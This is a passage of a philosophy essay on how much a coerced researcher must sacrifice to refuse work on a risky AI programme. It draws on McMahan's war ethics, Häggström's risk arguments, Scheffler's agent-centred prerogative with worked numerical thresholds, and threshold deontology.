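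The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an idea in Woollard's earlier work that suggests one. If people had to sacrifice their bodies and time whenever this would help others slightly more than it harmed them, their bodies and time would not truly belong to them. By the same reasoning, the stranger's body would not truly belong to him if the woman were allowed to stab him to get his antidote. So she gives up nothing that was hers when she leaves him alone, even though she dies.

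### What McMahan expects of soldiers

States have long ordered people to take part in killing and punished those who refused. On the traditional view, soldiers do no wrong by fighting in an unjust war if they obey the rules about how to fight. Jeff McMahan, the best-known critic of this view, asks us in *On the Moral Equality of Combatants* to imagine that someone will shoot you unless you fight McMahan to the death. He argues that the threat gives you no more right to kill him than a failing organ would give you to take one of his. He allows that such threats can excuse people, roughly in proportion to the severity of the threat.

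Michael Walzer, who defends the traditional view, points out that states coerce and deceive the people who fight for them. McMahan (2004), in *The Ethics of Killing in War*, replies that these facts are at best excuses. They may show that a soldier does not deserve blame or punishment, but not that he acted permissibly. The same would be true of a researcher who joined to escape execution, if joining is like fighting in an unjust war.

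An unfair penalty does not remove the duty to refuse either. A soldier may realise that a war is unjust only when he is already in a combat zone, where his army perhaps can't risk letting people leave. McMahan (2011), in *Duty, Obedience, Desert, and Proportionality in War*, thinks morality may require such a soldier to refuse and suffer the penalty, even though it is unfair.

McMahan does make an exception for gladiators. In most fights, the Romans would have executed both men if they refused but spared the winner if they fought, so each man had better prospects if both fought. McMahan concludes that each could permissibly try to kill the other. The exception doesn't apply to the researcher, because the people whom the programme endangers gain nothing when she joins to save herself.

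A more important difference between her and the soldiers is that her work may serve a just aim. McMahan is mainly concerned with wars fought for an unjust cause, such as conquest. He suspects that soldiers have a different moral status if their war has a just cause but is wrong for another reason, such as causing more destruction than the cause justifies. An AI programme that aims to cure diseases or defend the country would resemble a war of that sort if it were reckless, so McMahan's conclusion about soldiers may not apply to the people who work on it.

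### A small part in what other people do

A soldier may kill people with his own rifle, whereas the researcher would write code alongside hundreds of colleagues. The programme's leaders would decide whether to launch the result.

The small size of her contribution doesn't clear her. If ten people push an occupied car off a cliff when nine could have managed it, all ten have taken part in killing the driver. In *Causeless complicity*, Kutz (2007) reaches a similar conclusion about US government lawyers who, after the attacks of September 2001, wrote memoranda arguing that laws against torture did not protect large categories of detainees. Kutz thinks that much of the abuse would probably have happened even if they had refused, but that they still share in the wrong. He compares them to someone who gives a burglar a spare set of tools that the burglar never needs. In his view, an accomplice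 need only do something that *could* have made a difference.

Alexander Solzhenitsyn urged people not to let wrongs come into the world through them. The legal philosopher John Gardner is puzzled by how a wrong could come through someone who made no causal contribution to it. The researcher needn't settle this dispute, because if her code goes into the system, she contributes causally to whatever the system does, even if someone else would have written similar code in her place.

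She also doesn't escape responsibility just because other people make the final decision. Alex Kaiserman thinks that contributing to a harm can count even when the contribution passes through another person's actions. He cites an English judge's example of a man who sells a gun for use in a murder. The seller may not care whether the victim lives or dies, but he still aids the murder.

The seller, however, knows what the gun is for. According to Kutz, English law makes someone an accomplice if he knows that his acts will tend to help a crime, while the dominant American rule requires him to intend to help. If we apply these tests to morality, neither makes the researcher an accomplice to killing, because nobody in the programme intends to kill anyone or knows that anyone will die. But she has studied the plans and knows that the programme puts people at risk. If she is an accomplice to anything,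 it is to imposing that risk, so we need to know whether imposing it is wrong.

### Putting everyone at risk

No one may kill a pedestrian to get to a concert on time, but people drive to concerts every day, and every trip carries a small chance of killing someone. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* notes that most people assume driving is a clear example of a permissible risk. So risking death is not prohibited outright in the way killing is, and whether a risk is permissible depends a good deal on how large it is and what it is for.

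The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks that the leading AI companies impose far more risk than is permissible. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he describes a taxi carrying a passenger and two close relatives towards a bridge that has begun to lift. Any sensible passenger would reject the driver's suggestion to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

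Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was then about to release GPT-5. Nobody had a reliable estimate of the chance that GPT-5 would cause a catastrophe, which could kill eight billion people instead of four. Unlike the driver, Altman had not asked the people he might be endangering. Häggström thinks these differences make Altman's duty of restraint even stronger than the driver's. He grants that a new AI model could do far more good than saving five minutes. This weakens the comparison more than he suggests, because a driver with a dying child in the back might be right to jump.

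Häggström borrows the term *Faust parameter* from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who uses it for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept for the sake of continued AI development. Aaronson sets his own at 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give a figure for his own, but he says it is far below the current risk, which he thinks is well above 10%. He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release had a 2% chance of ending humanity, we would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

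Häggström is more cautious about consent, because if everyone could veto any project that put them at risk, hardly any large project could go ahead. He therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which well-informed voters treat AI risk as a central issue. Winning an election about taxes would not be enough for the researcher's government to meet this standard.

Altman could have held back GPT-5 without going to prison. To see whether the researcher's greater sacrifice matters, imagine that a gunman gets into Häggström's taxi and threatens to shoot the driver unless he jumps the gap. It would be wrong for the driver to kill one of his three passengers to save himself, but it is much less clear that it would be wrong to expose them to a 1% risk of death, or 0.03 expected deaths, when he will otherwise die. Some passengers might agree that he should jump.

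The gunman might instead threaten the captain of a ferry with 3,000 passengers and demand a short cut that has a 1% chance of drowning them all. That is 30 expected deaths, and the captain should probably refuse. Each passenger faces the same 1% risk as in the taxi, so this judgment depends on adding up the risks to different people, which some philosophers reject. If the judgment is right, the number of potential victims matters when complying would only risk killing them, even though one victim is enough to forbid complying when death is certain.

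### The operator, the trainer and the payroll clerk

How much a recruit is obliged to sacrifice also depends on her job. Suppose three people know about the danger and will all go to prison, or die, if they refuse.

The operator launches the finished system knowing it has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Nobody else's decision comes between her act and the deaths, and if the worst happens, she will have killed eight billion people. She is in the ferry captain's position on a larger scale, so she should refuse even if the government will execute her for it. A much smaller danger would be enough. If the system had the same 10% chance of killing only a town of 8,000 people, launching it would cause 800 expected deaths, and it would be hard to defend doing that to save one life. Someone who doubts that the soldier must jump on a grenade to save a town could still think that the operator must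 die rather than expose a town to this risk.

The trainer makes the system more capable, but others decide whether to launch it. If Häggström is right that launching would be wrong, the trainer knowingly helps others do wrong. She can't excuse herself by saying that someone else would do her job. The companies point to their competitors in the same way, and Häggström thinks this explains their behaviour but doesn't excuse it. But his case against Altman doesn't show how much she must give up to avoid helping.

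If a gang that plans to murder a family orders a locksmith to open their front door, he should go to prison rather than obey, and perhaps he should die. If the gang plans only a burglary that has a 10% chance of ending in a death, and he is one of several locksmiths working on the door, we might expect him to accept a beating rather than help, but not to die. The trainer's work is like the locksmith's in the burglary because her part is small, others will make the final decision, and the harm may never happen. She is still responsible for her part, but she may not have to sacrifice as much as the operator to avoid it, unless the number of people at risk offsets these differences.

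The trainer might plan to join now and refuse later, if the leaders try to launch a system that she thinks is unsafe. McMahan (2013), in *The Moral Responsibility of Volunteer Soldiers*, thinks that nearly all those who enlist trusting themselves to recognise and refuse an unjust war are deluded, because military training, loyalty to comrades, official lies and fear of punishment make refusal rare. He doesn't conclude that nobody should enlist, since most countries need an army and some use theirs better than others, but he wants soldiers to have a legal right to refuse particular wars. Without such a right, the trainer would face the same prison sentence for refusing later, after months of loyalty to her team had made it harder.

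The programme could not last long without the payroll clerk's work, but she would do the same work for a hospital. Kutz points out that almost any act can count as assistance, so the law relies on people's states of mind to limit who is an accomplice. Under the American test, the clerk is not an accomplice if she only wants the staff to get their wages. A test based only on knowledge might include her, but it might also include the electricity supplier and the baker who delivers bread to the canteen. It is hard to believe that all these people must go to prison rather than keep working. If the clerk has such a duty, it must come from the good that her refusal would do, perhaps by delaying a launch until inspectors arrive. Her refusal would then be a rescue, and the argument for it would depend on the stakes.

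### When refusing withdraws protection

Perhaps the government wants the researcher for a team that tests the system for dangerous behaviour and can delay its launch. The prohibition on harming others gives her no reason to turn down work that only makes people safer. If she refuses, the public loses some of its protection, and she might be letting people die.

It matters when the researcher refuses. Someone who never becomes a lifeguard harms nobody by staying at home, but a lifeguard who walks off mid-shift comes close to harming the swimmers who relied on him. Likewise, the researcher may be freer to turn down the testing post than to abandon it a week before the launch, when nobody has time to take over.

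Armies face this problem too. Cheyney Ryan sets out the argument that a democracy can't rely on its army for defence if soldiers may refuse to fight in wars they consider unjust. McMahan thinks this fear is exaggerated. Many people have fought in unjust wars they believed were just, but he doubts anyone can find many just wars of self-defence that a democracy lost because its soldiers had moral objections. Soldiers might more often refuse to fight in wars to protect foreigners, but most people think such wars are optional when the rescuers would have to sacrifice a great deal. People usually think the same about personal rescues, so a tester might be free to decline if the work put her in serious danger.

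McMahan's reassurance that soldiers will rarely refuse to defend their country may not carry over to AI. He expects few refusals because soldiers tend to trust their country and want to protect their families. The researchers most likely to refuse to work on a dangerous AI programme are the ones who worry about the danger, and a testing team needs those researchers most.

Many jobs also involve both preventing harm and contributing to it. A tester's report may expose a flaw, or it may give the leaders the reassurance they want before a launch. Someone who accepts moral constraints can't decide whether to refuse just by adding up the good and bad effects. Bernard Williams's chemist faces the same conflict when he could slow down weapons research by joining it. If signing a misleading report would make the tester a party to a reckless launch, she must not sign it just to keep a post in which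 she could prevent something worse, unless the constraint gives way when a catastrophe threatens. She does no wrong by writing an honest report, even if the leaders ignore it.

The researcher in the original case is most like the trainer, because the government wants her to build the system. If building it is wrong, she should give up her career rather than help, even if her refusal makes no difference to the outcome. It is harder to require her to accept ten years in prison, and harder still to require her to die, because she would be making a small contribution to a risk, and the driver with a gun to his head may be allowed to impose a risk himself. She must give up more to avoid endangering people than to rescue them, so a smaller catastrophe could be enough to oblige her to refuse than to oblige her to attempt a rescue. But only the size of the danger could give her a duty to accept prison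 or death, and it would have to outweigh whatever permission she has to protect herself.

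## How a permission to protect oneself weakens as stakes rise

Whether the danger outweighs the researcher's permission to protect herself depends on how much that permission weighs. The best-known answer comes from Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1994, first published in 1982). Scheffler agrees with act consequentialists that people may always do what has the best results, but he denies that they always have to.

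Scheffler starts from Bernard Williams's complaint that utilitarianism would make people abandon the projects they have built their lives around whenever doing so would produce more good overall. Scheffler points out that virtually every moral view makes people set their projects aside "if things get bad enough", so this can't be utilitarianism's distinctive flaw. He thinks the problem is that utilitarianism lets people pursue their projects only in strict proportion to the good this does. A pianist, for example, could practise only when no other use of her afternoon would do more good.

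### Scheffler's formula

His remedy is to let people give their own interests extra weight. Call this weight *M*. A person may choose an act with worse results as long as they are worse by no more than *M* times the sacrifice that the better act would take. So the researcher has a duty to refuse only when

overall good done by refusing > *M* × her sacrifice.

If *M* is 1,000, she need not die to save 900 strangers, but she must die to save 1,100.

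Under the formula, she *may* count her interests *M* times over, but she doesn't have to. This avoids a problem that Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, finds in Thomas Nagel's account of the limits of duty. If a soldier's reasons to live outweighed his comrades' need, it would be hard to explain how he could be permitted to jump on a grenade to save them. Kagan finds the opposite problem in Heyd, who holds that reasons to pursue one's own ends and reasons to promote human welfare can't be compared in strength. In that case, nobody could have a duty to save a life, even when doing so required almost no sacrifice.

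Scheffler permits people to give their own interests *M* times the usual weight, and *M* is the same whether ten people are in danger or ten billion. At high stakes, people lose the permission to protect themselves only because the harm to others outweighs their own loss even after it is multiplied by *M*, so strictly speaking the permission itself doesn't weaken.

In *Moral demands and the far future*, Mogensen notes that Scheffler's prerogative protects people's projects and commitments, which may not coincide with their welfare. If losses to these projects and commitments count, a researcher who cares more about preventing catastrophe than about anything else would lose less by refusing to build a potentially catastrophic system than one who has always dreamed of building it.

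The short version also covers only two acts, whereas Scheffler compares a person's choice with every better act open to them. If the researcher could leave the country before the order took effect and lose only her job, she couldn't defend joining by pointing out that the government would execute her for refusing openly.

Scheffler also suggests that people who make a promise ordinarily give up the right to give their own interests extra weight when deciding whether to keep it. A tester who had promised the public that she would report dangerous flaws might therefore not be permitted to keep quiet merely to protect herself.

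### When she would have to accept execution

Suppose the government will execute the researcher if she refuses. We can measure both sides in lives, so that her sacrifice is one life, and count only the eight billion people now alive. She must then refuse if

*d* × 8 billion > *M*.

(Her own death also makes the outcome worse by one life, but that is too small to matter here.) With *M* at 1,000, she must refuse once *d* passes one in 8 million. So she must refuse at the cost of her life if *d* is one in a million, but may join if it is one in a billion. If she instead faces ten years in prison, and that is a fifth as bad as death, the threshold falls to one in 40 million.

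The answer now depends on *M*. Scheffler doesn't give a figure, but we can use ordinary rescues to limit it. Mogensen points out that, on plausible assumptions about risk, a person with weight *M* need not accept more than an *n*/*M* chance of dying to save *n* people for certain. So anyone who thinks a swimmer must run a one-in-100,000 risk of drowning to save a child can't set *M* above 100,000.

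| *M* | Greatest risk of death a person must run to save one stranger | Value of *d* above which the researcher must accept execution, counting 8 billion people | The same, counting 10^16 future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 100 billion |
| 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 80 | 1 in 100 million |

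Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% and the researcher is nearly irreplaceable, so that her refusal removes a thousandth of that risk. Then *d* is one in 10,000, and she must accept execution even if *M* is 100,000. If her refusal removes only one part in 100,000 of the risk, *d* is one in a million, and she must accept execution if *M* is 1,000 but not if it is 100,000. Both values of *M* seem reasonable, so the formula does not settle this second case.

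With *M* at 100 million, she is for practical purposes free to save herself. She would have a duty to die only if her refusal lowered the probability of catastrophe by one in 80, which is a fortieth of the risk if Irving's 50% is right. If the superforecasters' 0.38% is right, the whole risk is less than one in 80, so she would have no such duty even if her refusal removed all of it.

But a weight of 100 million is absurd in ordinary life. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, put the risk of dying at about one in a million for every 500 miles of driving. If *M* were 100 million, a person could permissibly refuse to drive more than five miles to save a stranger's life because of the risk to their own.

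These figures also assume that the researcher will certainly live if she joins. The more dangerous the programme is, the less she gives up by refusing, because she is more likely to die even if she joins. If the programme has a 50% chance of killing everyone, execution takes away only an even chance of survival. Her expected sacrifice is then half a life, so with *M* at 1,000 she must refuse once *d* passes one in 16 million, rather than one in 8 million.

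### Counting people who may never be born

Extinction would also prevent people from being born. Mogensen supposes that the Earth remains habitable for another billion years, with at least a billion people alive at any time. If each lives about a hundred years, there will be 10^16 future lives, more than a million for every person alive today. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's welfare, so each happy life that never begins is a loss.

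In the last column of the table, with *M* at 1,000, the researcher must die rather than join once *d* passes one in 10 trillion. She would be free to join when *d* is one in 100 million only if she valued her own life at 100 million times a stranger's.

Someone who believes in the prerogative might accept such a number and judge *M* by its implications. A smaller *M* would oblige people to die for tiny reductions in risk, which could be taken as evidence for a larger one. Mogensen replies that *M* has other implications too.

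He considers a future in which humanity may settle other star systems and run minds on computers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculates that if such a future has even a 1% chance, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth 10^20 lives. *M* must therefore be above 10^20 for people to be permitted to refuse to die for so small a reduction. But then nobody would have to run a risk of more than about one in 12 billion to save all eight billion people now alive. On the driving figures above, a one-mile trip to the supermarket is about 25 times as dangerous as that, so a person could refuse to make the trip even if it would save everyone.

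Economists who discount the welfare of future people face a similar difficulty. At a discount rate of 1% a year, sparing one living person a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth about as much as preventing 4 × 10^15 deaths five thousand years from now.

Mogensen takes his result as a reason to doubt that giving extra weight to one's own interests can keep morality from demanding too much. He doesn't conclude that people must die for minute reductions in risk. If a supporter of the five-premise argument instead keeps the formula and accepts the duty, the duty will extend far beyond AI researchers, to anyone whose death could make extinction very slightly less likely. If that is unbelievable, there is a mistake either in the formula or in the way we have counted.

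Many people would object to counting possible future people, because they don't think it is a loss when a happy person never comes to exist. Mogensen argues that the far future would still matter enormously on this view, since vast numbers of future people might have lives full of suffering. But extinction would prevent those lives too, so their possibility gives the researcher no extra reason to avert it. Someone who takes this view can go back to counting only the eight billion people now alive.

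### Harming others for one's own gain

Critics of consequentialism complain that it demands too much of people and that it permits too much, since it allows killing one person to save two. Scheffler proposed his prerogative to answer the first complaint. Kagan objects that the prerogative makes the second problem worse, because it lets people harm others for their own benefit as well as decline to help them.

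Suppose a woman can inherit some money by killing a stranger, and each of them has about fifty years left to live. If *M* is 1,000, she may kill him if the money is worth slightly more to her than a thousandth of her remaining life, or about 18 days. If *M* is 100 million, a benefit worth about 16 seconds of life is enough.

Scheffler says that morality need not make room for the projects of a sadist who tortures prisoners for a living or a mercenary who loves violence. He can also explain why duties not to harm are often stricter than duties to help. Refraining from harm usually leaves people free to do almost anything else, while helping can limit what else they do and so require a larger sacrifice. But this doesn't resolve the inheritance case, because the formula would treat the woman the same way if she had to spend that sum to save the stranger.

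The obvious repair is to let people give their own interests less extra weight, or none, when they would be harming others. This brings back part of the distinction between harming and failing to help that Scheffler found hard to justify. It also makes the prerogative less useful to the researcher, since joining may harm people, or at least endanger them.

If the taxi driver with a gun to his head may jump the gap, but the ferry captain may not take the short cut, then someone who faces death may impose 0.03 expected deaths on others but not 30. The weight a person may give their own life when imposing risks on others would then lie somewhere between 0.03 and 30. Even at 30, the researcher would have to accept execution if joining raised the probability of catastrophe by more than about one in 270 million. That limit seems right for the operator who launches the system. The trainer could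 reply that her smaller role allows her to give her own life more weight than the captain can.

### A principle that stops short of heroism

Greaves and MacAskill defend *strong longtermism*, the view that in the most important decisions we face today, we should choose what is near-best for the far future. To persuade people who aren't consequentialists, they rely on a principle about high stakes. They hold that "one ought to choose a near-best option" when some options are far better than others, judged impartially, choosing well would not breach any serious constraint, and "the personal prerogatives are comparatively minor".

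This principle is modest, and it doesn't require the researcher to accept prison or death, because her permission to avoid them is not minor. Greaves and MacAskill can't mean that even her death is minor compared with eight billion lives, because they allow that some acts, such as saving the life of one's own child, might be permissible however high the stakes. If every permission counted as minor whenever enough lives were at risk, there could be no such exceptions. The principle does apply to someone who can refuse by finding another job. Greaves and MacAskill are most interested in decisions about careers and donations, and they say the sacrifices involved are nowhere near those that people might have an absolute right to avoid.

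Greaves and MacAskill relied on a broader principle in the 2019 draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They wrote that when the stakes are very high, "constraints and prerogatives tend to be outweighed", so that people ought to do what is best. Mogensen discusses a principle of this kind in *Staking our future*, and doubts that tiny benefits to very many people add up to a strong reason for one person to act. The broader principle seems to apply to the researcher, but "tend to" leaves room for exceptions, and Greaves and MacAskill allow in the same draft that people may never have to give up their lives.

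The five-premise argument therefore needs a principle that neither version supplies:

*For every sacrifice, however great, there is some amount of good that would make it a duty.*

This principle rules out any limit on what morality can require. Scheffler doesn't endorse it, because he leaves open whether some sacrifices are so great that no stakes could oblige people to make them. His remark that projects must give way when things get bad enough isn't about giving up one's life. Even someone who accepts the principle still needs premise 5, that the researcher's refusal would do enough good.

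Greaves and MacAskill's best evidence for such a demanding duty comes from war. In the draft, they say that people in Britain during the Second World War had to live much more frugally, separate from their families and take significant risks with their lives. If that is right, high stakes can oblige people to give up years of ordinary life, and perhaps even to accept ten years in prison.

A duty to accept execution is harder to justify in this way. Most people who enlist in a war can hope to come home, and few would say a soldier must volunteer for a mission nobody will return from. Wartime sacrifices are also easier to ask for because millions of people make them together, whereas the researcher would go to prison while her colleagues kept working.

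### Whether anyone has a general duty to do good

Under both Scheffler's formula and the stakes principle, helping others is a duty unless something outweighs it. Charlotte Unruh rejects this starting point in "Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best", her chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (eds. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025). She calls the view behind the stakes principle "constrained utilitarianism" because it starts with an unlimited duty to do good and then adds exceptions.

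Unruh thinks the duty to help is limited from the start. People must help others often enough, but they have considerable freedom to decide whom to help and how. They have no general duty to do the most good, even when that would not be particularly burdensome. She draws on David Wiggins, who describes a beneficent person as someone who helps this neighbour or supports that cause because each is worth caring about, not to increase the total amount of good in the world. A nurse who devotes her life to the patients on her ward has not failed in her duty just because she could have saved more people by working on pandemics.

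If Unruh is right, premises 3 and 4 both fail when refusal is a rescue. The researcher would have no duty to save everyone, so she wouldn't need her sacrifice to excuse her from one. But Unruh's view is about helping, so it wouldn't permit the operator to launch a dangerous system.

Richard Chappell, a philosopher sympathetic to utilitarianism, replies with cases in which helping takes no effort. A man is drowning, and your finger is resting on a button that would send a robot lifeguard to save him. You lift your finger without pressing the button, and explain that saving him would do nothing for music, your chosen cause. Chappell thinks no decent person could do this. Kagan makes a similar point against Heyd, who sees morality as the minimum that society needs to survive. On that view, people would not be required to save a life even when doing so involved no sacrifice.

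Chappell then adds a second button that would support the arts, and supposes that only the first press has any effect. Some people may think you can press the arts button and let the man drown. But if the button that saves him would also stop a genocide, Chappell says, choosing the arts would be indecent.

He also rejects the claim that doing the most good means caring about a total instead of about people. Someone who cares about each person separately still has to choose when she can't help everyone, and if she gives each person's interests their due weight, she will often save the larger number.

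I find the button cases convincing up to a point. They show that strangers can have a claim on us whatever our own causes are, and that numbers affect which causes we may favour. But pressing a button requires no sacrifice, so someone can agree with Chappell about every case and still think that the researcher may save her own life. Similarly, we can insist that a passer-by must pull a child out of a pond without believing that she must drown to save him.

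Chappell also thinks philosophers pay too much attention to duty. Good people want to act well, not merely to avoid doing wrong, so they care about choosing the better option whether or not it is a duty. This may be good advice for the researcher, but it leaves open whether joining would be wrong.

### A fixed weight, a falling weight and a cap

A fixed *M* has trouble fitting both everyday life and emergencies. Suppose that a £1,000 donation would save a life, and that losing the money would be as bad for a comfortable donor as losing one day of the fifty years she has left, or about one part in 18,000. She may keep the money only if *M* is above about 18,000. But the soldier must jump on the grenade to save a town of 8,000 people only if *M* is below 8,000, so no single value both lets the donor keep her money and requires the soldier to save the town.

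The weight might instead fall as the stakes rise. *M* could be 20,000 when someone asks for a donation and only 5 when everyone is in danger. *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (1997) proposes a prerogative that, unlike Scheffler's, does not make the relation between values, costs and reasons proportional. With *M* at 5, the researcher would have to accept execution once *d* passed one in 1.6 billion. She would then have a duty to refuse if that averted 8 expected deaths, whereas a fixed weight of 1,000 would leave her free to join.

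The researcher's refusal would avert 8 expected deaths, which is no more of an emergency than a bus crash. *M* therefore falls to 5 in her case only if it depends on how many people the programme endangers, however little she can do about it. The wartime cases seem to work like that, since one more recruit hardly changes the outcome of a war. But the recruit's duty may come from something else, such as the unfairness of leaving the fighting to others. Without an explanation of that kind, it is hard to see why a danger that the researcher can barely affect should make her own life count for less.

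A cap, like Fishkin's limit on duty, applies to the sacrifice itself. Suppose *M* is 1,000, but nobody has to give up more than the equivalent of a 50% chance of death. The researcher may have to go to prison, if ten years there is a fifth as bad as dying, but she need not accept certain execution, however many people her refusal might save. A cap also avoids the problem raised by Mogensen's supermarket example. Someone must still drive to the supermarket to save the world, since the risk of the drive is far below the cap, but she need not die to reduce the risk of extinction very slightly. No value of *M* alone gives both results once we count enough future lives.

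As with the soldier and the town, it is hard to say where the limit should fall. If it were a 50% risk of death, a person would have to run that risk to save 501 people, but could refuse a 51% risk to save eight billion.

A cap also protects the researcher least when she is most afraid of the programme. If she put the risk at 70%, as Marcus Williams of OpenAI did, execution would take away only a 30% chance of survival, which is below the cap. She would then have to refuse and be executed if doing so averted more than 300 expected deaths. To avoid this, someone who believes in the cap would have to apply it only to what the government does to the researcher, and ignore the danger she would face by joining.

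## Threshold deontology and the point at which a duty of sacrifice begins

Many philosophers who believe in constraints forbid killing one person to save a few others but think this prohibition gives way at some point. They have to say where, and philosophers who believe in prerogatives face a similar problem. If a catastrophe can lift the prohibition on killing, perhaps it can also cancel a permission to protect oneself.

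In *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, Johnson (2019) describes two people who could save lives by killing. Leona is a surgeon whose five patients will die without transplants, and a healthy patient who has come in for a check-up could supply all the organs. Janik has discovered that nuclear devices are about to kill everyone between Washington and Boston. He can stop them only with a detonator that somebody has put inside an innocent bystander, and removing it would kill the bystander.

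Most people think Leona must not kill. An *absolutist*, who believes that constraints never give way, thinks Janik must not kill either. A *threshold deontologist* thinks he may, because the constraint holds only until the harm from keeping it passes some level, the *threshold*. An act consequentialist would let Leona kill too, but a threshold deontologist requires a ratio of lives saved to lives taken far higher than five to one. Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, quotes Thomas Nagel, who gave fifty deaths as an example of an evil large enough to justify killing one innocent person. Michael Moore, a legal philosopher, sets the threshold for torture so high that perhaps no decision an interrogator actually faces would reach it.

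### One threshold or a sliding scale

Most threshold deontologists prefer a *sliding scale*, on which graver violations are justified only if they prevent greater harms. They reject the simplest version of the view, which sets the same threshold for every constraint, because it has absurd implications. If that threshold were 100 lives, it would be wrong to lie to save 99 people. Samantha Brennan, whom Cook quotes, thinks much less must be at stake before we may punch someone on the nose than before we may kill them.

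The number of victims complicates the scale. Wonnell (2011), in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, supposes that we may kill ten innocent people only to save ten thousand, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. That ratio would forbid killing 10 million innocent people with an atomic bomb to save the whole human race, then about 7 billion people, because that would save only 700 people for each person killed. Wonnell concludes that no fixed ratio fits our judgments about both cases. Scheffler's fixed multiplier likewise did not fit both the donor and the soldier.

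Sacrifices can have a sliding scale too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which a person must accept a headache if the benefit to others would be at least five times as great, but must give up her legs or her life only if the benefit would be twenty or thirty times as great. On this view, the researcher would have to give up her job for a small benefit to others, but her life only for a disproportionately larger one. A cap might still exempt her from the very worst losses, such as being tortured to death.

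### Whether Janik may kill or must

Alexander (2000), in *Deontology at the Threshold*, describes killing past the threshold as "permissible or mandatory". The difference matters because a person may refuse to kill if killing is merely permissible, but not if it is mandatory.

Anthony Ellis imagines terrorists who will blow up a hijacked plane carrying 400 people unless we murder someone. Cook discusses the case and suggests that the threshold is a range. Murdering one person might be wrong if it saves up to 49 people, optional if it saves between 50 and 100, and a duty if it saves more than 100. He thinks this matches our intuitions, which are firm when the number saved is low, hazy as it rises, and firm again when it is very high.

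Johnson also thinks Janik can have a duty to kill, but she denies that the constraint then disappears. She compares him with Claudia, a rich entrepreneur who can save 10,000 people by giving a million dollars to a very efficient charity. Suppose the bomb in Janik's case threatens 10,001 people, so that killing the bystander also saves 10,000 on balance. We would admire Claudia for acting gladly and without hesitation, but we would be alarmed if Janik did the same. Johnson thinks he should feel what Stephen de Wijze calls *tragic-remorse*, a mixture of guilt, anguish and pride that suits someone who has done a terrible thing because he had to. On her view, Janik has done nothing wrong, but his remorse is a way of respecting the person he killed.

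### Why one more passenger should matter

Suppose the threshold for murder is exactly 100 lives. If a hijacked plane carries 99 people, we may not murder anyone to save them, but if it carries one more, we may. The hundredth passenger's life is worth no more than anyone else's, so why should her presence make a murder permissible?

Any view that weighs one thing against another, including Scheffler's, has such a tipping point. Ellis's objection is more serious. Deontologists think murder is wrong in itself, whereas the passengers' deaths are a result to be avoided. If no common scale measures the two, no number of passengers can be the right threshold, and a philosopher who picks 100 might as well have picked 20 or 2,000.

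Alexander argues that thresholds have strange consequences even if we know where they are. In one of his cases, which Cook discusses, the threshold for torturing an innocent person is 100 lives. A terrorist has hidden 100 hostages and several bombs, and the police torture his innocent mother to make him talk. He reveals where one hostage is. Only 99 people are still in danger, so it seems the police must stop, even though they have tortured her and saved only one person.

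Cook replies that we should judge the torture as a whole. If it will save all 100 hostages, the police may continue until they have found the last one. But he adds that if the terrorist stops talking after revealing where 50 of them are, the torture was never permissible.

The researcher can't use a threshold that depends on hindsight. If *d* is one in a million, her refusal will almost certainly save nobody, so she will almost certainly turn out to have had no duty to refuse. If thresholds apply to her at all, they must apply to the deaths she can expect to avert at the time she decides.

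### Where a threshold could come from

Alexander also suspects that thresholds are ad hoc, and that deontologists add them only because they can't bear to let a city die for the sake of a principle. Moore answers with a comparison he credits to Joseph Raz. Water can rise behind a dam for a long time before any spills over, and the last inch causes a flood only because of all the water beneath it. Similarly, the hundredth passenger has no special power, because the other 99 counted all along. This makes the tipping point less mysterious, but it doesn't explain why the threshold is where it is, in the way an engineer can explain the height of a dam.

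*The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), a chapter in Heidi Hurd's volume on Alexander's influence, contains a better answer to the charge that thresholds are ad hoc. On this account, the more stringent duty takes priority on both sides of the threshold. The duty not to kill is more stringent than the duty to save five people but less stringent than the duty to save millions. The threshold is the point at which the duty to save becomes the more stringent one, so it isn't a separate addition to the theory. To find that point, though, we would need a way to measure stringency that doesn't already assume which duty takes priority.

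Johnson derives thresholds from the same respect for persons that leads deontologists to forbid killing. She thinks respecting people includes *acknowledging* them, which means giving them a real part in our deliberations when our choices affect them. If Janik would spare the bystander no matter how many people the bomb threatened, nothing about those people could change his decision, so she thinks they would have no real part in his deliberations. An absolutist can reply that the threatened people do affect what Janik should do, since he must look for another way to stop the bomb and run serious risks himself to save them.

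Even if Johnson is right, her argument shows only that *some* number of lives is enough. To explain why five are too few for Leona, she adds that harming people is more disrespectful than letting them come to harm. To find the exact threshold, she relies on *reflective equilibrium*, the process of adjusting our principles and our judgments about cases until they fit together.

Cook proposes finding the threshold by asking people about many imaginary cases and averaging their considered judgments within each culture, because he agrees with Ellis that no scale compares murders with deaths prevented. Alexander had already written that even if almost everyone's intuition favoured a threshold of 56, he would want to know why that should settle the matter. Ellis had objected that people must be able to assess the morality of their own group, and Cook answers that groups can change their minds after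 reflection and debate.

That does little to help someone who disagrees with her group now. In 1943, average opinion in Germany and Austria would probably not have supported Jägerstätter, but that would not have shown he was mistaken. A government also should not be able to make joining a dangerous AI programme permissible by persuading most of its citizens that the programme is worth the risk.

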